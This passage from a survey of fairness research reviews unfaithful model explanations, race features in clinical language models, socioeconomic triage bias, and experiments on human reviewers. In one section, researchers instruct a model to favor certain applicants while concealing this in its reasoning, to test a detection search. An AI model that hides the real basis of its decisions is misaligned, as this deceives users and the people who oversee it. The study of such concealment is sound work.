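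Models also misreport which factors influence their choices when nothing sensitive is involved. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between options such as two drugs rated on efficacy, safety and other qualities. A simple formula fitted to each model's earlier choices predicted about 80% of its new ones. The quality a model named as most important was also the most important in its formula only 61% of the time.

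Models seem to mention demographic factors even less often. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) found that when models answered questions designed to reveal social bias, their explanations consistently left out information about people's identity, no matter how much it affected the answers.

### Explanations that differ by group

A model may give two people different explanations for the same decision. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave five models decisions from hiring, medical, credit and legal cases and asked them only to justify those decisions. Each of the 80 scenarios came in two versions that differed in a person's demographic details, usually signaled by a name. The study compared the explanations on eight measures, including length, tone and number of distinct reasons.

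All eight measures showed statistically significant differences, but this result means little. The study used the absolute difference within each pair, which is never negative. If one group's explanation is ten words longer in the first pair and ten words shorter in the second, the average absolute difference is ten words, even though neither group gets longer explanations on average. Any two texts are likely to differ somewhat, and the study did not measure how much explanations vary when the group stays the same.

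The signed differences are more informative. Explanations about women averaged 17.3 more words and 1.25 more reasons than those about men. Explanations about Muslims gave 1.55 fewer reasons than those about Christians (p = 0.032), but this result rests on only eight scenarios. It is one of at least 25 such comparisons, so it would not be significant after the Bonferroni correction. Differences by race were small and not significant.

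Wording elsewhere in a case can also shape an explanation. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models write short recommendations for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. The recommendations for women generally used more words about warmth and fewer about assertiveness. But the female résumés also contained words such as "empathetic," while the male résumés contained words such as "decisive," which may have contributed to the difference.

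To separate the two influences, the researchers tested each type of wording with both male and female names and pronouns on 300 résumés. The recommendations varied mostly with the wording. Names and pronouns had a significant effect in only one of 16 comparisons.

In the main experiment, every model gave the male versions higher salary estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8%. In the follow-up, when DeepSeek played an ordinary recruiter, a male name and pronouns raised its estimate by 1.5% and the male wording raised it by 1.0%. A search limited to yes-or-no hiring decisions could therefore find that a model favors women but miss that it gives them lower salary estimates.

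### Edits that change more than one thing

Arcuschin and colleagues' search has a similar problem whenever an edit changes more than the intended factor. In their published example of formal writing, an applicant requests a loan for a vacation. The casual version says that the applicant wants to relax and have a great time, while the formal one says that the trip will let the applicant's family recharge. The model approved only the formal version, but it may have done so because of the mention of family rather than the formal style.

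The Spanish example has the same flaw, since the edit added experience in translating documents as well as fluency. The model also cites the candidate's bilingualism in its reasoning for that example. The search still counted Spanish fluency as unmentioned because the model cited it in only 11.8% of cases, under the 30% limit.

The rating step removed 42% of the proposed factors, including 65% of those for hiring. Older age was one of the factors removed, because the edits that made candidates seem older also gave them longer careers. Strict checking reduces false findings but can leave an important protected attribute untested. One of the researchers rated 75 pairs by hand and came within one point of GPT-5.2's rating for 80% of them. A one-point difference can still decide whether a pair is accepted, since the minimum passing rating is 4.

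### Reliance on model judges

The search also depends on GPT-5-mini to classify whether a model's reasoning cites a factor. Its classifications matched human judgments in 84 of 100 samples. Its errors were more often false reports of a mention than missed mentions, and false reports make the search discard real biases. In a separate check, the researchers instructed a model to favor or disfavor certain applicants and not to reveal this in its reasoning. The search found 34 of 40 such biases and missed the other six because GPT-5-mini flagged mentions that were not given as reasons.

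The choice of judge can matter much more than these figures suggest. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 answers in which models had followed a misleading hint. By these methods, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6% of cases. One model ranked first of 12 by one method and seventh by another. Much of the disagreement came from whether a method counted a passing mention of the hint or required the reasoning to present it as a basis for the answer.

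This uncertainty mainly affects the factors that the search discards. Claude cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of its loan reversals, so a different judge would be unlikely to raise that figure above 30%. But a stricter judge could find more unmentioned biases among the many factors that GPT-5-mini counted as cited.

### Factors that nobody proposes

The search can find only biases that o3 proposes after reading 30 cases. When the researchers ran the loan search five times on one model, it found gender bias every time but bias toward ethnic minorities only twice. A single run that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model is unbiased. The search also changes one factor at a time, so it could miss a bias that affects only people with a combination of traits, such as the migrant mothers in Rotterdam.

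Users can add their own factors to the list. A lender could include age, disability or any characteristic that has caused complaints, and write the edits by hand where automatic ones would change too much.

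## Race in clinical language models: reading internal features

Arcuschin and colleagues' search can test only the factors that a person or a model proposes. Another approach is to look inside the model for concepts linked to race. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a language model's activations as a few active features out of thousands. People then label these features from examples. In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used sparse autoencoders to study how two models process hospital notes. They found a feature that responded to mentions of Black patients and also to cocaine use and incarceration.

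### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single number in a model's activations often responds to several unrelated subjects, so reading the numbers one at a time reveals little. One hypothesis, which *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes, is that networks represent more concepts than they have numbers, so the concepts have to share. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) gives its two steps:

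z = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Here x is the list of activations for one word or part of a word. The first step converts x into z, which lists the strength of each feature. W₁ and b₁ are learned weights and constants, and σ typically sets negative values to zero. Each feature also has a direction, which is a column of W₂. The second step multiplies each direction by its feature's strength and adds up the results to build x̂, an approximation of x.

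Training minimizes

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term is the approximation error. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose an activation is (5, 4) and three features have the directions (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Strengths of 5, 2 and 0 reproduce the activation exactly, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 2 × (1, 0) = (5, 4). Strengths of 0, 5 and 4 also do. The first solution has the lower penalty because its strengths add up to 7 instead of 9. If the first feature represents race, a researcher can remove the feature by setting its strength to zero, which changes the activation to (2, 0).

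The autoencoder learns its features without a predefined list of concepts. A person or another language model then labels each feature by reading the passages in which it is strongest.

### The feature that best predicted race

Ahsan and Wallace studied two versions of Google's Gemma-2, with about 2 billion and 9 billion weights (2B and 9B). They used existing autoencoders with about 16,000 features for a middle layer of each model. The text came from discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves the hospital. All the patients were adults who had reported their race as Black or White, but only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race.

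The researchers recorded the highest strength each feature reached in each summary. They trained a logistic regression to predict the patient's race from these numbers. The feature with the largest weight, used alone, predicted race with an AUC of 0.63 in the 2B model and 0.72 in the 9B model.

The feature activated most strongly on terms such as "African-American." It also activated on preterm labor and gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy), which are more common among Black patients. But it activated on passages about cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and altercations with the police as well. The researchers found a similar feature in gpt-oss-20b, a larger model from OpenAI.

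These associations do not prove that the feature affects the models' answers. The selection method may also have made them look more typical than they are. Choosing the most predictive of 16,000 features favors a feature that responds to anything more common in Black patients' notes, whether or not it is the model's main representation of race.

### Strengthening the feature

To test for an effect on answers, Ahsan and Wallace gave the models 500 accounts of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The models had to state the patient's race first, then answer "Yes" or "No" and give their reasoning. The researchers compared the answers with those they got after strengthening the feature:

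new strength = old strength + α × (highest strength of any feature)

The factor α sets the size of the push. The researchers also tried this with features for White patients:

| Model | Feature strengthened | Answers that stated this race | Change in share judged at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | Black | 100% | +51 points |
| Gemma-2 2B | White | 80% | −1 point |
| Gemma-2 9B | Black | 78% | +80 points |
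| Gemma-2 9B | White | 100% | +9 points |

This is causal evidence because each comparison uses the same note twice, so any change in the model's answers must come from the edit to the activations. Across different notes, the feature could correlate with the answers because Black and White patients' notes can differ in diagnoses, medications and much else. The journalists in the Rotterdam case used the same logic when they changed only the gender in a welfare recipient's record.

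However, the edit may change more than race. The feature also responds to incarceration and violence, so strengthening it could make the model treat the patient as someone with that history. In the 9B model, the share of patients judged at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 80 points, but only 78% of the answers stated that the patient was Black. The model must therefore have newly judged at least a few patients to be at risk without calling them Black. Ahsan and Wallace describe the experiment as manipulating only race, a stronger claim than their evidence supports.

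The size of the effect also depends on the choice of α. The researchers tried a range of values on 100 other accounts to find one that produced many "Yes" answers while keeping the text fluent. The 51 and 80 points therefore measure how much a deliberate intervention can change the models' answers, and the effect of a patient's race in ordinary use could be much smaller.

The comparison with White patients is imperfect too. In the middle layers, the researchers found only features that responded to any use of the word "white," including "white blood cell." They had to use features from later layers, where an edit has fewer layers left to influence the answer. In the 9B model, they also used an α of 0.9 for the White feature and 0.06 for the Black one. Still, the edits made the models describe most patients as White, with little effect on the predicted risk.

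### Reasons that leave out race again

The edited models' reasoning never contained words such as "African," "Black" or "racial." In one example, the 2B model wrote before the edit that the note did not mention race and answered "No." After the edit, it gave the race as African American and answered "Yes," citing stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition.

A doctor reading the second answer would see the patient's race, because the prompt required the model to state it, but would see no sign that race had affected the assessment. The model also gave its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning could not have influenced the answer. This order makes the experiment a weaker test of chain of thought than Ahsan and Wallace suggest, although it closely resembles how a busy doctor might use such a model.

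### Removing the feature or instructing the model

If a feature contributes to bias, removing it might help. Ahsan and Wallace first tried this on a simple task, in which the models invented a short story about a patient with a given condition. They generated 500 stories per condition and counted how many featured Black patients. They then compared removing the feature with adding an instruction to avoid demographics that merely reflect stereotypes:

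| Condition | Model | Black patients, no change | With instruction | With feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

The instruction lowered the share by an average of 18 percentage points, and removing the feature lowered it by 34. The study counts a lower share as better but sets no target for any condition. Fibroids and gestational hypertension are more common among Black women, so an accurate set of stories would not match the racial makeup of the population.

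The researchers next used real accounts of hospital stays. They inserted "African-American" or "white" into otherwise identical text and asked whether the patient was at risk of a condition. In a separate set of 100 paired cases, they asked whether to give a patient pain medication, which every patient should have received. A model gives "Yes" and "No" each a score before it answers, and the researchers measured bias as

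gap = (Yes − No for the Black version) − (Yes − No for the White version)

A gap of 0.15 would raise the chance of "Yes" from 50% to about 54%, and a gap of 0.51 to about 62%. This time the researchers removed every feature they could find related to race or ethnicity, seven in the 2B model and nine in the 9B model.

| Task | Model | Original gap | Effect of removing the features |
|---|---|---|---|
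| Risk of cocaine abuse | 2B | 0.15 | None |
| Risk of gestational hypertension | 2B | 0.18 | Gap shrank by 0.03 |
| Risk of uterine fibroids | 9B | 0.51 | Gap shrank by 0.05 |
| Pain medication | 2B | 0.17 | None |
| Pain medication | 9B | −0.20 | None |

All the original gaps were statistically significant, but they did not always disadvantage Black patients. The smaller model was more likely to give them pain medication, and the larger one was less likely.

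On real notes, removing the features barely helped, even when the researchers did it in five layers at once. Unlike on the invented stories, a one-sentence instruction not to make assumptions based on race worked better, significantly narrowing the gap in four of the five tasks. In the cocaine task, the instruction overcorrected and made the model lean toward "Yes" for White patients.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that a simple task may rely on a concentrated representation of race, while a long clinical note mixes race with many medical concepts. Removing every feature that carries some information about race could therefore also remove useful medical information. Karvonen and Marks had more success editing a single race direction at every layer of their résumé screeners, but the models and tasks differed, so this does not show which method is better for medicine.

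How researchers remove features can also worsen bias or reduce accuracy. Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, tested an image model for gender imbalance in its search results. On their measure, where 0 means no imbalance, the original model scored 0.11. Setting the gender features to zero in the usual way raised the score to 0.26. Choosing the features by a different method lowered it to 0.06 but made the model much less accurate at its main task. When the researchers instead used the autoencoder only to find a gender direction and removed that direction from the original activations, the score was 0.08, with almost no loss of accuracy.

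*Position* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. Ahsan and Wallace's results fit this view, since the autoencoder pointed to an association with incarceration that they might not have thought to test.

### Misleading labels

Interpreting a feature depends on having an accurate label for it. The researchers began with labels from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogs features, but many made little sense for hospital notes. One feature was labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" but responded to replacements of heart valves and tubes in the notes. Another had a label about highways and responded to words such as "bypass," which in a hospital usually refers to surgery.

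To write better labels, the researchers gave another language model ten medical passages in which a feature was strongest and ten in which it was inactive. They scored each label by whether it could predict which other passages would activate the feature. This fixed many obvious errors, but one feature that responded to any ethnicity still got a label about Russian patients.

Accurate labels can also leave out signs of bias. The new label for the 2B model's Black feature contains only the term "African-American." The researchers saw the link to cocaine and incarceration when they read the passages themselves, so an auditor who searched only the labels would have missed it.

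Reading the passages does not reveal every error. *DECODE* (2026) describes feature absorption, in which a feature seems to track a concept but fails to respond in some cases because another feature responds instead, though each looks coherent when examined alone. If this happens with race, removing the obvious feature leaves part of the information in place, which could be one reason the removals had so little effect.

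### When race is medically relevant

Ahsan and Wallace did not aim to make their models ignore race in every task, because equal rates of a diagnosis across groups could hide real differences in how common a disease is. An earlier risk model, for example, used race to compensate for gaps in Black patients' recorded family histories.

Their risk tasks addressed the narrower question of whether a particular patient's notes contained evidence of a condition. The higher rate of fibroids among Black women is not evidence in any patient's notes, so the researchers reasoned that race should not change the answer. If a model does use race, they would want the explanation to make this clear so that a doctor could disagree.

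Experts do not always want identical answers for different patients. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, graders compared questions about patients who differed in some aspect of identity. They judged that the answers should be the same in 91% of pairs, so a difference could be appropriate in the other 9%. A counterfactual test would count these differences as bias unless someone with medical knowledge reviewed them first.

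### Hidden and visible bias

A bias is visible if it changes a model's decisions or answers, and hidden if it appears only in the activations. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, measured both in three small models. They separately averaged the activations for statements by experts ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and by novices, then subtracted one average from the other. This difference, rather than a sparse autoencoder feature, served as their direction for perceived competence. They used a user's position along this direction as a competence score.

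The researchers wrote prompts from 2,000 work questions across 20 occupations, adding a phrase about the user such as "I'm a woman" or "I'm low income." Competence scores varied with race, gender and income. Gemma-2 2B, for example, gave White and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users. The researchers also measured the reading level of the visible answers, based on word and sentence length and the share of unfamiliar words. Reading level varied with income in all three models but little with race or gender.

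Pushing activations toward the expert end of the competence direction raised the reading level of answers. Pushes along this direction also changed hiring decisions on 111 résumés. Gemma-2 2B normally accepted 50% of the candidates, compared with 75% after a push one way and 25% after a push the other way. Without a push, hiring rates did not differ significantly by race or gender.

The evidence for hidden racial and gender bias has some weaknesses. A caption in the paper reports no significant differences by race or gender, which is hard to reconcile with the main text unless the caption refers only to reading level. In the hiring test, Llama-3 8B often gave rejected candidates higher competence scores than accepted ones, so the direction may not measure competence in that model. Reading level is also just one kind of behavior. Answers at the same level could still differ in tone or advice,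 so a different test might detect some of the bias that looks hidden.

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, tested mortgage decisions using 1,500 pairs of invented applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. Gemma-3 12B showed no racial gap in approvals, yet the difference between its activations for the two versions grew through most of its layers. Adding a magnified copy of this difference to the activations at certain layers reversed nearly all the decisions. The effect was strong in one direction and weak in the other, and the stronger direction varied between models.

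The researchers multiplied the average difference by 5 to 40, so the reversals show what the model can do under extreme conditions rather than how it treats a real application. They also tried sparse autoencoders but could not trace the difference to particular features, so failing to find a race feature is poor evidence that race has no influence.

Hidden bias does no harm while it leaves a model's outputs unaffected, but a new prompt or further training could bring it out. In Karvonen and Marks' résumé tests, bias emerged when the prompts included details about an employer. A suspicious pattern in the activations is therefore a good reason to test more realistic prompts, but it cannot replace those tests.

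### Income and housing in medical answers

Socio-economic bias is often visible in medical recommendations. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* tested ten models on digestive complaints and collected 136,000 answers. The models were more likely to recommend a mental health assessment for homeless patients of every race and for low-income patients. The odds ratio for low-income patients was 1.49, which would raise a 20% chance to about 27%.

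Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) found in *New Model, Old Risks?* that GPT-5's decisions varied with patients' social characteristics at least as much as those of the older GPT-4o.

Wong (2026), in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, looked at whether a model has to be told about a patient's circumstances. Every prompt described the same two weeks of headache, blurred vision and nausea, which can indicate dangerous pressure in the skull. Some prompts added a sentence about insurance, work or housing, and others added only a ZIP code from a rich or poor area. The table shows how often three models recommended the emergency room:

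| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Poor ZIP codes minus rich ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23% (nicer part of the city) | 73% (public housing) | 11.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% (private insurance) | 100% (uninsured) | −0.1 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 87% (two jobs, no insurance) | 100% (uninsured) | 2.0 points |

The middle columns use only 30 answers per description, and GPT-5.4-mini's highest and lowest values are both for uninsured patients, so its result provides little evidence about income. Gemini's response to ZIP codes is better established because it appeared in all six pairs of areas, although the areas may also differ in racial makeup.

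Gemini's reasoning did not reveal this. None of 2,100 answers to prompts with a ZIP code mentioned income, cost or location. When prompts described patients' circumstances, its average danger rating stayed between 7.8 and 8.0 out of 10, even though the emergency-room rate ranged from 23% to 73%.

Models sometimes mention social circumstances when a prompt draws attention to them. In *Robust or Suggestible?*, Liu, Zhang and Bala (2025) asked GPT-4o whether cancer patients would have a particular drug side effect. They told the model that the answer without any social information was "Yes", then asked it to reconsider in light of one added fact. In one version of the test, GPT-4o kept the answer "Yes" for 76% of homeless patients and 52% of homeowners. Some of its explanations cited homelessness or home ownership. Because the prompt drew attention to the added fact, the study is weak evidence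 of how the model would treat a patient whose housing was mentioned only in passing.

Instructions to ignore irrelevant patient details help some models more than others. When Wong told the models to judge urgency without regard to occupation, insurance or address, Claude's 37-point range disappeared, but Gemini's gap between poor and rich ZIP codes only fell to 5.8 points, and it grew for one pair of areas. *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?* (Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz, 2025) tested six models on two epilepsy cases, each with a wealthy and a marginalized patient. An instruction to disregard irrelevant facts cut the gap in correct diagnoses from 45 points to 27. For the marginalized patient, Gemini 3 Pro rose from 0% to 100% correct, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 30% to 0%. Each of these percentages comes from ten answers. The two patients also differed in sex and origin,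 so the gap is not purely socio-economic.

Sending poorer patients to the emergency room more often can be justified, because US emergency rooms must treat people who cannot pay, and some patients cannot get an appointment with a specialist. Wong accepts that this may sometimes be the right decision, but objects to a model assuming it from a ZIP code without telling the patient. The symptoms in the test also called for urgent care whatever the patient's income, so better access to a specialist did not make it safe for richer patients to wait. Gemini sent patients from the rich ZIP codes to the emergency room only 58% to 72% of the time.

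## Experiments on people who judge fairness from explanations

An explanation helps against bias only if the person reading it, such as a loan officer or recruiter who can overrule the model, notices that something is wrong and then changes the right decisions. In experiments on both steps, participants usually objected when they saw a model using race or gender but often missed proxies for them, and explanations alone did not reliably make their decisions fairer.

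### Four styles of explanation for a reoffending model

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked 160 US crowd workers to judge software that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. The researchers trained a logistic regression on the Broward County records used in the COMPAS debate, with race as an input. About half the participants judged this model, and the others judged a version trained on data adjusted to reduce racial bias. The adjustment changed the weight on being African American from 0.177 to −0.036.

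Each participant saw one style of explanation:

| Style | Content | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Plus and minus signs for the weight of each input | Whole model |
| Demographic | Share of past defendants in each category, such as an age group, with the predicted outcome | Whole model |
| Sensitivity | Changes to the defendant's details that would reverse the prediction | One prediction |
| Case-based | Share of past defendants with identical details who had the predicted outcome | One prediction |

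Each participant judged six defendants and rated from 1 to 7 how fairly the software had made each prediction. For two of the six, changing the defendant's race would have reversed the original model's prediction. Participants rated these two predictions clearly less fair than the others (F = 103, where a value near 1 would mean no effect). They also rated the original model less fair than the adjusted one. Explanations of a single prediction made these two predictions stand out more than explanations of the whole model did. The clearest contrast was between the sensitivity and influence styles (p = 0.02).

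Participants' views on using race in such predictions also mattered. The roughly one-third who considered it fair or were neutral did not rate the original model as less fair than the adjusted one. This result needs confirmation, because the researchers found it after fitting several statistical models and had only about 20 people for each combination of model and explanation style.

The experiment also made the problem easier to spot than it would be in practice. Changing a person's race reversed only 23 of roughly 1,000 test predictions, but these made up a third of the cases each participant saw. Because participants only rated fairness, the results do not show whether the explanations would have improved decisions.

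### Highlighted words and overruled recommendations

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) measured people's decisions in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They recruited 600 people online to decide whether each of 14 short biographies described a professor or a teacher. A model recommended an answer for each biography, and participants earned a small bonus for each correct decision.

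One group saw only the recommendations. A second group also saw highlighted words from a model that used job-related words, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten." A third saw highlights from a model that used words associated with gender, such as "husband," "wife" and pronouns. The highlights came from LIME, software that alters the text and fits a simple model to the changes in the prediction.

The researchers picked biographies on which the two models agreed, so all three groups received identical recommendations. Six of the 14 were wrong, and every error followed a stereotype. The models labeled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

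| Result | No highlights | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Average fairness rating, from 1 to 5 | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| How much more often participants mistook female professors for teachers than male ones | 19.3 points | Larger gap | 9.7 points |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas article, Gallaga reports that participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the model when they saw gendered highlights than job-related ones. They overruled more correct recommendations as well as more wrong ones.

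This can narrow a gap without improving accuracy. In an invented example, a model labels 20 women as teachers, but ten of them are professors. A reviewer who relabels ten of the women as professors at random will, on average, correct five mistakes and make five new ones. Accuracy stays the same, but the number of female professors labeled as teachers falls from ten to five.

The choice of biographies made the gender gap in errors easy to narrow. The recommendations mislabeled three of the four female professors and none of the three male ones, a gap of 75 percentage points. A participant who reversed one in five recommendations at random would narrow it to 45 points on average. The smaller gap in the gendered group is therefore weak evidence that participants could tell which recommendations were biased.

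Job-related highlights had the opposite effect. Participants followed more of the stereotyped recommendations, and the gaps between men and women grew, even though the recommendations were as biased as before.

### A visible attribute compared with a proxy

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested proxies directly in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Their 350 US participants judged whether loan applicants would repay on time. The applications came from Prosper, a lending website, but the researchers invented each applicant's gender and university. They made men more likely to repay than women (60% against 40%) and trained models on the resulting data.

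Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university, where attending a women's college served as a proxy for gender. In both versions, the model predicted repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. The women's rate was 0.67 of the men's, below the 0.8 required by the 80% rule.

Participants judged ten applicants, then learned that the model had failed the 80% rule, and judged ten more. Some of those who saw applicants' universities also learned how strongly each university was associated with women. More than half of participants saw a bar chart for each applicant showing how much each input contributed to the prediction.

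The table shows changes in the model's perceived fairness, on a five-point scale, and in the ratio of women's to men's acceptance rates in participants' decisions. Results marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

| Change | Gender shown: rating | Gender shown: ratio | University shown: rating | University shown: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding charts | −0.89 | −0.13 | +0.11 (n.s.) | −0.10 |
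| Disclosing the bias, without charts | −0.29 (n.s.) | +0.09 (n.s.) | −0.21 (n.s.) | +0.04 (n.s.) |
| Disclosing the bias, with charts | −0.01 (n.s.) | +0.09 (n.s.) | −0.43 | +0.10 |
| Disclosing the bias and the college link, without charts | | | −0.42 | +0.06 (n.s.) |
| Disclosing the bias and the college link, with charts | | | −0.66 | +0.16 |

Charts helped participants notice bias when gender was visible, but those participants accepted 13 percentage points fewer women than participants without charts. When the charts showed universities, participants did not notice the bias and accepted 7 points fewer women. Some repeated the model's bias as their own opinion, writing that an applicant from a women's college had not gone to a good school. Another participant, who knew about the bias, wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to."

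The charts also raised measured accuracy, by 4 points with gender and 2 with universities. This is weak evidence in favor of the charts, because the researchers had built a difference in repayment into the data and used it to estimate the correct answers. Participants therefore scored higher when they followed the model's bias.

Among people who had charts, disclosing both the bias and the college link raised women's acceptance rate by 10 points, but the charts had already lowered that rate. The ratio was only 0.03 higher than among people who had neither charts nor disclosures, and the difference was not significant.

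Goyal and colleagues conclude that neither explanations nor disclosures are enough alone, but the evidence for combining them is weaker than the table suggests. Disclosing the college link raised women's acceptance rate by 8 points among people without charts, almost as much as among people with charts. The increase without charts was not significant, but that group had only 48 people, compared with 69 with charts. Everyone also answered questions about gender fairness between the two rounds. Those questions alone may have made some participants more careful, and no group did the second round without a disclosure for comparison.

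In every condition, participants' decisions were still more equal than the model's recommendations. Human review helped somewhat, but the charts made it less effective.

Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang, Liang and Yin on bids for rental housing, in which explanations of a biased model led people to make less fair decisions even after they could no longer see the model's predictions.

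### Why people object to one input and miss another

People seem to suspect unfairness when an explanation shows that a model uses a sensitive attribute, and to be reassured when it shows none. The biography experiment gives the clearest evidence, because fairness ratings differed by a full point even though the recommendations were the same. Both reactions can be wrong, since including race in a medical risk model can correct an underestimate of Black patients' risk, and a lending model that leaves out gender can still disadvantage women based on the colleges they attended.

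These reactions may change with more information. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research in which people changed their views of sensitive inputs after learning that removing them could harm disadvantaged groups. But a list of highlighted words does not show this, or that Bryn Mawr is a women's college. One loan participant suspected that it was, but did not know how to judge from the chart whether the prediction was biased.

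Noticing a sensitive input also affected decisions differently across experiments. Highlighting gendered words in biographies led people to resist stereotypes about professors, while people who saw gender in a loan chart accepted fewer women. The rest of the explanation may account for the difference. In the biographies, only gender-related words were highlighted, so the recommendation had little visible support. In the loan charts, gender was one of six inputs, and the other five gave people seemingly legitimate reasons to agree with the recommendation. One participant who rejected a woman explained that the negatives "aside from gender" still pointed to late payment.

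Language models that screen résumés may raise the same problem, because their written reasons cite experience and skills but leave out race and gender. These reasons resemble the job-related highlights, which made people more willing to accept stereotyped recommendations. The comparison is only suggestive, since these experiments used charts, highlights and short template sentences, and fluent prose may affect readers differently.

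### Charts that show a model's overall bias

Another approach is to show reviewers how biased the model is. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people in the US, with equal numbers of Black and White men and women, to make a series of parole decisions. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart. The chart showed the size and direction of the AI's ethnic bias and how much each input contributed to it.

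The researchers measured how much each participant's accuracy differed between Black and White candidates, ignoring the direction of the difference. The average gap shrank from 26.6 percentage points to 11.1, and they concluded that the charts had made people fairer. But participants made more decisions in each successive condition, and small samples produce large gaps by chance. The last column below gives the average gap for an unbiased person with a 60% chance of getting each decision right:

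| Condition | Decisions per person | Measured gap | Gap expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | About 27 points |
| With recommendations | 16 | 16.7 points | About 19 points |
| With recommendations and charts | 32 | 11.1 points | About 14 points |

Chance alone could therefore explain the improvement. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the study and judged the effect of the unequal numbers insignificant, but this simple calculation gives good reason to doubt that. A fair test would compare the same number of decisions in each condition.

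Other results were mixed. Overall accuracy stayed near 60%, while the share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% to 63%. Participants correctly identified the amount of bias in the chart 65% of the time and its direction 60%. They also found the system harder to use with charts, rating its usability 65.2 out of 100, compared with 72.8 without them. The charts contained simulated values, and the recommendations were right only half the time by design, so the experiment could not show whether an accurate chart would help people catch a real model's mistakes.

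### Explanations that fit some groups better than others

Even a careful reader can go wrong if the explanation describes the model poorly. LIME and similar methods explain a complex model by fitting a simpler one that imitates it. Fidelity measures how well the simpler model matches the original:

fidelity = (1/N) Σ L(B(xᵢ), E(xᵢ))

Here B(xᵢ) is the original model's answer for person i, E(xᵢ) is the simpler model's answer, and N is the number of people. In the simplest version, L is 1 when the answers match and 0 when they differ, so fidelity is the share of matching answers.

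Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants:

| Group | Applicants | Matching answers | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| B | 100 | 75 | 75% |
| **All** | **1,000** | **930** | **93%** |

The average of 93% looks good because group A makes up most of it. For group B, the simpler model's explanation is wrong for one decision in four.

These mismatches can also hide bias. Say that the original model approves 540 people in group A (60%) and 40 in group B (40%), while the simpler model approves 531 (59%) and 55 (55%). The real gap is 20 points, but the explanation shows a gap of only 4. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, prove the general rule:

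gap in E − gap in B = average of (E − B) in group A − average of (E − B) in group B

In the example, 4 − 20 = −1 − 15. An explanation preserves the model's approval gap only if its average error is the same in both groups.

The researchers measured fidelity on four datasets, with two kinds of original model. The table shows the average difference in LIME's fidelity between groups, in percentage points:

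| Prediction | Groups | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 2.4 | 20.6 |
| Law student passes the bar exam | Race | 1.5 | 12.2 |
| Patient dies in intensive care | Sex | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Defendant reoffends | Race | 0.3 | 2.4 |

LIME fits linear models, which may explain why it matched logistic regression better. For the neural network that predicted bar exam results, fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 points below the average. SHAP had no gaps when it used every input, because the contributions it assigns to the inputs add up to the model's score. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited it to fewer inputs, as people often do to keep an explanation short.

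The larger group can get the worse explanations, although Popoola and Sheppard cite research that found systematically worse explanations for minorities. In the income data, LIME's fidelity for one sex was 6.9 points below average and 20.6 points below its fidelity for the other. These figures imply that the sex with the less faithful explanations made up about two-thirds of the people.

For neural networks, retraining LIME to give more weight to the cases it got wrong reduced the gaps on three of the four datasets but did not eliminate them. Rebalancing the groups helped less with another method that used a small decision tree as the explanation. Correcting the original model for bias cut the decision tree's gap on the bar exam data from 7.4 points to 0.8. But when the researchers made the predicted pass rates nearly equal across groups, the model predicted that more than 99% of students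 would pass, which made it nearly useless.

Balagopalan and colleagues also simulated law school admissions and found that less fair explanations led to worse decisions about disadvantaged groups. The decision-makers were simulated, so the result shows that harm is possible but not how admissions staff would behave.

### The dispute over fairness benefits

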